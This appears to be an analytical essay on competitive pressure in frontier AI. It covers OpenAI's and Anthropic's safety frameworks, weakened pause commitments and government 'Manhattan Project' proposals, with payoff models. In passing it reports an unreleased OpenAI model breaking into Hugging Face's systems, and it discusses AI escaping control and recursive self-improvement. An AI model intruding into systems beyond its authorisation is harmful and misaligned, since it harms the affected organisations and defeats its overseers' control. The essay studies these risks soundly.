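OpenAI's updated method relies on automated tests, supplemented by deeper expert reviews. Automation could explain shorter reviews without any loss of care, because a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. It could also hide a loss of care if the tests miss what a patient expert would find. The biologists Hill and Stein surveyed likewise planned to finish much sooner when they expected a rival, while dropping few of the listed checks. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but it does not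 prove that competition was the cause.

The updated framework is clearer evidence that rivals affect OpenAI's safety rules. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

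There is a sensible argument for this. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone design a dangerous virus, a criminal can use that model instead. OpenAI's refusal to help then prevents little harm, and strict safeguards mainly inconvenience honest biologists.

The argument is much weaker when each company's model adds to a shared hazard. If each of two models has an independent 10% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. The first company's carelessness does not make the second company's model any safer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

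The rule could also start a downward spiral if every developer had it, with each relaxing its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. The promise of public acknowledgement is more useful because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

In 2026 OpenAI showed that it will sometimes give up speed. In August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its new monitoring required about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026),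 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race, though OpenAI made them only after an incident of its own. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.

OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. On 1 September it was still using the old version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability and referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework, including the provision on rivals. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep that provision.

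## Anthropic: joining the race in order to make it safer

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a competitor to OpenAI. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Amodei had left after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and its approach to safety. Anthropic's founders argued that a careful developer could make the whole industry safer. OpenAI's founders had wanted to be first so that someone worse would not be, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals copying it rather than on being first.

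### The case for a careful competitor

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began his career as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks that refusing to build AI would deny people these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic also believes that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, and that developers who care about safety should therefore be at the frontier. It says so in the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, according to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history*.

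The argument also depends on one company being able to influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so better practice can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls the spread of better practice the race to the top. Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its standards to hire the best researchers. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. Amodei claims that, as a result, the overall risk from AI is lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

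A company can influence others in this way without winning the race. But if several developers release powerful systems, a new developer also adds danger. The following calculation, which is not Amodei's, shows how much influence the new developer needs to offset the danger it adds.

Suppose three developers are already building powerful AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.9³, or 72.9%. A fourth developer then joins with a risk of its own, q, and its influence changes each rival's risk to r. The world is safer only if

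(1 − q)(1 − r)³ > 0.729.

| Newcomer's own risk (q) | Each rival's risk (r) must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 6.8% |

A newcomer that is twice as safe as its rivals therefore has to cut their risk by about a sixth before its entry lowers the overall risk. If its entry also makes them hurry, adding 2 percentage points to each rival's risk, its example has to lower that risk by 3.6 points instead of 1.6.

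Amodei writes that the race to the top works better when a company is in the lead, because it can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He does not estimate the size of either effect. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two, but thinks its record supports the strategy.

The claim that others will build AI anyway was also easier to defend in 2021, when Anthropic was a small newcomer. By late 2026 it had the highest-ranked model, so it was one of the companies the others felt they had to keep up with.

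### Which practices spread

The best example of imitation is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023 to set out the safeguards that more dangerous models would need. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic is judging its own success here, but the research organisation GovAI agrees in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws also bind companies that would not have followed Anthropic's example.

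It is less clear how much safer this made anyone. A company can publish a framework and still leave itself a lot of freedom, as OpenAI did with its provision on less careful rivals.

Giving outside evaluators access to the company is a newer practice that may also be spreading. In September 2026 Anthropic promised them permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI has since announced that it will allow evaluators inside in some form, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. But a White House accord that autumn called for similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government rather than to Anthropic.

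Amodei's evidence about hiring is an anecdote. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He does not name a company or a practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic may cite whatever they think it values. That would mislead rivals about what attracts researchers.

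Rivals appear to copy Anthropic's frameworks and reports more readily than restrictions that would lose them business. Anthropic says that several companies built filters against biological weapons similar to its own. But its filters also block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says competitors sometimes advertise that their models are more permissive. He also says that, as far as he knows, no other frontier company refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. Both statements appear in a long reply to a critic in October 2026, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

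### Did Anthropic's models make others hurry?

Anthropic could have started the commercial race itself. According to Futurism, Amodei held back a powerful model in 2022 because of safety concerns, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Futurism calls the story a cornerstone of Anthropic's mythology. If it is accurate, Anthropic gave up the publicity and customers that went to OpenAI and delayed the race by only a few months, which supports its belief that others will go ahead without it.

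It is hard to show that any of Anthropic's later releases made a rival hurry, because developers rarely explain why they chose a release date. Frontier models also take months to prepare, so a company that releases one a few weeks after Anthropic cannot have started it in response, although it may have launched it earlier than planned. Google's rapid releases in autumn 2026 could have been a reaction to Anthropic, to OpenAI, or to its own poor summer.

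Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, shows why the effects are difficult to separate. Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it made them generally available. The partners used them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

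Demis Hassabis, who leads a rival lab, published his plan for testing frontier models partly because Mythos's abilities worried him. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model made policymakers more willing to act. But every competitor also learned from the news of Mythos that such abilities were within reach. By September OpenAI had a model that it rated "Critical" for hacking. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have got there as soon without Mythos.

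### The promise to pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's promise did not depend on what its competitors did.

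The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever others do, such as keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. A separate list covers what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans when it comes to AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's own plans are to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and systematically test Claude's behaviour. It says that it cannot guarantee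 by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, it has to say so in the report. If this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that can elect most of the board, must both approve the report. The old policy didn't require the company to publish such a comparison, so this is a real gain in openness.

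Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, such as ones that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
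| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If the race is close and a single competitor is careless, neither of the first two situations applies, and Anthropic has made no promise to delay. Long leads have been rare since 2023, so this may be the most likely situation. It is also the one in which the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

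Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026).

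The company gave other reasons for changing its policy. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but for biology the results were ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial. The federal government had done little. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report, for example, said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but changing the policy openly was more honest.

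These are serious difficulties, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause even if rivals do not is useful mainly because it applies when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before such a time came. Anthropic itself says that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its argument also has the same weakness as OpenAI's provision on rivals. Where the danger is a shared hazard, one company's pause removes one source of risk, whatever the others do.

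The change may also affect what other companies commit to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. OpenAI had made part of its own framework depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic did. The two frameworks had come to resemble each other in a way that the race to the top was supposed to prevent, although this does not show that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

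### Two races at once

Mowshowitz accepts much of Amodei's description but draws a different conclusion. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also compete in a "race to the top" on safety, and that this leads its rivals to speed up in both races. Accelerating AI development in exchange for better safety practices is worthwhile only if those practices are good enough. He thinks Anthropic's are still badly inadequate, so if every company copied them, they would all reach dangerous AI sooner and still be unprepared.

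The difficulty of the problem therefore matters more than Anthropic's sincerity. If AI is safe when developers test thoroughly, guard their systems and fix the problems they find, a company that spreads these habits could do enough good to justify some acceleration. Mowshowitz agrees that such safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not think they will be enough for superintelligence, which may need methods that nobody has discovered yet. In that case, having more time to find those methods would matter more than spreading good habits. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

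Mowshowitz also argues that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, although he says the effect is weaker. Yet after the White House accord, Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports Mowshowitz on this. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everyone else. So the clearest case of rivals copying Anthropic happened when it was not leading. Anthropic may have needed a model near the frontier for others to take it seriously, but staying near the frontier rather than leading would allow it to go more slowly than it has.

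### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days after its release.

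The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, two Nobel laureates, and campaigners for a halt to AI development. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they also include people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. Such a mixed group cannot agree on what Anthropic should do instead, but it can still object to the gap between the company's words and its actions. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as different.

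The strongest evidence for the first charge comes from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares. According to Mint, they describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, says the company warned the public about this process and boasted to investors that it was a competitive advantage. A company has to tell investors what it expects to profit from, so the filing doesn't prove bad faith. But it does mean Anthropic's new shareholders gain from the process Amodei wants to restrain.

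Amodei distinguishes this from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He calls that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. That gives its staff some time to study the model, but two weeks is short compared with the months between generations.

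The charge about weaker pledges is accurate for the promise to pause, although Anthropic announced that change publicly. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei replied to similar criticism in October by saying that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety transparency law, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different bills or drafts.

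A draft federal bill that leaked in September did more damage. Anthropic had shared it with congressional offices, and critics objected that it would replace many state laws and make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and promised to make the states' role clearer. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

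Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. Its fullest answer to such criticism is Amodei's October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine objections. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei considered four of them ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, including $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on automating AI research. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic had handled the last three badly, including the draft bill and a letter to Congress about Claude's hacking of outsiders.

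Amodei then gave his own list of nine decisions that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including the delay to Mythos and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the refusal. Mowshowitz agrees that all nine decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. It is weaker evidence about the race as a whole, because a company can make many sacrifices and still speed up its competitors more than it restrains them.

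### How its conduct differs from its rivals'

Anthropic does more on safety than other developers by most measures that outsiders can check. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on safety, and Anthropic came first with a C+ and led in five of six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, calls Anthropic unsafe, which is consistent with the ranking because the best grade can still be a poor one. The grades partly reflect what companies choose to disclose, which favours companies that publish long reports, as Anthropic does.

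Anthropic also differs in the restrictions it places on its customers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had gradually reversed an earlier ban on military uses. But Anthropic kept some limits on what the US military could do with its models, and was still fighting the government in court over them in November, at considerable risk to its business.

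Anthropic's legal structure partly resembles OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against a public mission, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can still elect most of the board now that the company has public shareholders, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. Neither structure has yet proved able to stop a company from competing when investors want it to.

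Anthropic behaves much like the other leading developers where the pressure of the race is greatest. It raises as much money as it can, buys enormous amounts of computing power, uses its models to build better ones, and releases new models often. It no longer promises to pause while a careless rival is close. Some of its staff found this hard to accept, and Fortune (2026) reported that one researcher, who thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives, had resigned.

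The clearest exception came at the end of November, when Anthropic said it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and had put new frontier releases on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pause in August had followed an incident of its own. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had declined in February to promise unilateral delays of this kind, and it made this one while its model was ranked first.

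## Proposals for a government "Manhattan Project" for AI

When Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, he meant a private nonprofit that would get ahead of Google. By 2024 the phrase usually meant something closer to the original, a crash programme backed by the American government to reach AGI before China. The comparison is a persuasive argument for speed because most people remember that the United States spent whatever it took and beat Germany to the bomb, while fewer remember that Germany had decided against a full effort before the project formally began.

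### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations. The Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 members voted for the report.

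The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought, and added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an average person in every area would meet the first description but fall far short of the second, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. Because the two descriptions set different goals, Congress would have had trouble telling when the programme had succeeded.

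The practical proposals were more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Neither measure would create a government laboratory or deal with safety.

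### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the best-known case for such a project five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He starts with military power, arguing in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

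Leopold Aschenbrenner does not think start-ups can handle superintelligence. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a private company probably cannot stop a determined state from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also objects to a chief executive commanding an AI system that could overthrow the government. He expects competing companies to hurry through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could slow down if its tests looked worrying.

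That last point implies that racing is a safety measure. With a two-year lead over China, the project could stop for six months and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead it could not. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because larger leads and merging teams usually lower the risk in the model. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture resembling the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He notes that the US government was slow in the 1940s too. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months.

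These examples come from the years when the government was doing too little. Someone who based the analogy on 1944, when the German threat had faded, would put more effort into learning what the rival was doing.

Parts of the forecast have held up well. Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026, and by the third quarter of that year Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at about that rate. He also expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking important systems on its own, to move Washington towards a government project. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. No merger followed, but his deadline has not passed yet.

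### What Washington has said and done

The White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, compares AI with the space race, which America won in public and without building a weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and its aim of "global AI dominance". It also quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", made in September 2026, when developers were asking to slow down.

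The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the wartime project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to use its supercomputers and research data to build an AI platform for research on subjects such as fusion and new materials. The mission's stated purpose is to use AI in research, not to build AGI.

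By late 2026 the United States had no publicly known government project of the kind the Commission recommended. The leading developers were still separate companies competing for customers, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. The White House accord that autumn set out voluntary commitments and left the companies in private hands. The government had also loosened export controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government does not consistently act as if it were in a race. Talk of a national race has therefore influenced the debate over regulation more than it has influenced who builds AI.

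### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises held by people who want to race and examine what follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give whichever country built it first a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Coming second would be tolerable if the first premise were false, and there would be no reason to expect China to race if the second were.

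If both are true, China knows that an American success would leave it helpless. It therefore has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this:

- China does not realise what is at stake, which contradicts the second premise.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres.
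- China expects to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the results, the United States loses its lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to attack. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which sets out how to secure a national project, Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory already. If that is right, an American sprint might speed up AI development in both countries.

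The premises also imply that the AI would be harder to control. An advantage over every other military would probably have to appear suddenly, because rivals could catch up or intervene if it developed gradually. But a sudden jump in ability leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge of it would have power over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

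This argument is strongest against people who fully accept both premises, as Aschenbrenner nearly does. Most of it does not apply to someone who expects AI to bring a large but limited advantage, but that person also has much less reason to want a crash programme.

### Would a rival hold back?

Aschenbrenner replies that China might race regardless of what America did. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lag could leave them permanently behind. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and expect the other to do the same.

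Katzke and Futerman answer that this misdescribes the choice, which they call a trust dilemma. In their model, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by doing whatever its rival does.

How much trust does it take? Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better when

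10q > 1 + q, or q > 1/9.

An 11% chance that the rival is honest would be enough, which fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections can be far from perfect. But this result depends on scoring being left behind at 0, only one point worse than a race. Their own premise is that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If being left behind scores −50 instead, the country needs to be 86% sure that the rival is honest. If a race is nearly as bad, at −40, the figure falls to 56%. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner therefore depends heavily on how much worse being left behind is than racing.

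Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose the US government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, but that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad. The US would then build it. Inspections could change this decision by lowering the 20%. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors would have a good chance of catching cheating because satellites can see large data centres, though they concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make cheating easier to hide.

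Rendall and colleagues question the other half of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which America would use its lead to work on safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They also doubt that China would do nothing while America gained the power to disarm it.

### The threat of sabotage

Some writers who share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes think a government project would invite attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state openly seeking AI dominance threatens its rivals, because it could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain power over the others. Its rivals would therefore try to stop it, first by spying and sabotaging its training runs, and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres.

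Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the leading AI powers' position and could keep the peace if governments manage it well. For example, governments could agree in advance which actions would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to know that nobody is rushing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues still want America to compete in other ways, such as making its own chips.

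The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. The precedent can therefore be cited both by those who think a country would attack a rival's AI project and by those who think it would not. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over what looked like harmless computing. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and a cyberattack might not stop a project for long. But the United States also risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly might take a similar risk.

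A single national project would also be easier to attack. Aschenbrenner wants to bring researchers and chips together so that the government can protect them, but Katzke and Futerman point out that this gives an enemy one target instead of several.

### RAND's game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the research institute RAND, model the race as a game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a benefit A, and the other receives B, which is usually smaller but still positive.

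If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than one half. When either country accelerates, both lose c because of the danger this creates.

A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Acceleration is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

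(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, before the cost.

| What happens | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| A country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| A country stays at baseline while its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

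When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. When the cost is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but each still will if it expects the other to, so the greater danger makes an agreement possible but not certain.

No value of c is high enough to stop a country from following a rival that has already accelerated, because in this game the full cost applies as soon as one country accelerates, and the second adds no danger by joining in. That seems wrong for a shared hazard. If a second reckless project doubled the cost, then in the right-hand column each country would get 0 if both accelerated, and a country that held back alone would get 14. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues mention that later work could change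 the assumption that one project brings the full cost.

They also consider a longer race, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p and the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. If a country earns C when both are careful and F when it accelerates alone, both can stay careful as long as

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When c is 10 and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the payoff from careful development must exceed the payoff from accelerating by at least 6 per round. If the chance is only 10%, a difference of about 0.7 is enough. Careful development is therefore easier to favor when AGI is further away, but only if it has the higher payoff in the meantime, and a company that releases its model first often has good commercial reasons to do so.

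### How alike are the two projects?

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and customer | One government | Private companies with investors and many customers |
| Openness | Secret | Public products, with many secret methods |
| End point | A test explosion | None that developers agree on |
| Scarce input | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Rival | An enemy in wartime | Mostly other American companies, and also China |

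The last row weakens the analogy most. In late 2026 the three leading developers were all subject to American law. Roosevelt could not regulate Germany's physicists, but Congress could make every American developer pass the same tests or wait the same number of weeks. Fear of China is a reason to limit how long they wait, but it does not explain why they cannot all wait together.

Public products also make it harder to misjudge a rival's position as badly as the Americans did in 1942. A secret government project would reduce this openness and bring back the conditions in which the wartime mistake lasted so long.

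Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as a weapon, at least at first. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI might instead be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of industries combine with their own equipment and knowledge to make different products. A government could then keep a particular weapon secret without controlling everyone who supplies the intelligence, as it does with most military technology. Aschenbrenner's own comparison with Boeing, which built both bombers and airliners, fits this view fairly well. Being first would also matter less, because a country's strength would depend on how widely it used AI. However, the weapon comparison becomes more convincing if AI can rapidly improve itself.

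Other differences make AI harder to restrain. The government could have ended the Manhattan Project by cutting off its money, but AI companies have many investors and paying customers, and if one company stops, its customers can go to another. AI development also has no equivalent of the first test explosion, after which everyone could have agreed that the job was done. Confirming that a system meets the Commission's definition of AGI would require testing every task a human mind can do.

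The comparison with nuclear weapons is most mixed for chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, because a government that knows where they are can limit who builds the most dangerous systems. Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced chips, so the supply is easy to trace, but countries could also easily come into conflict over it. Unlike stolen plutonium, however, a stolen model can be copied without limit. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, whereas no advance in physics would let a country build a bomb with almost no uranium or plutonium.

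### Is China racing to AGI?

There is little public evidence that China's government is trying to beat America to AGI. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that gain from light regulation, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false. Rendall and colleagues say they are judging only China's public behaviour, and they cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

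The Commission says in its report summary that China wants to dominate AI, computer chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. This supports a claim about industrial ambition but does not show that Beijing has singled out AGI as worth a crash programme. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

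Aschenbrenner answers that China has not yet made AI a priority. He compares it to Google in late 2022, which looked far behind OpenAI until it made AI a priority. He argues that China could build power stations faster than America and steal the methods it lacked. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what China would do if alarmed, and an American crash programme is one of the things most likely to alarm it.

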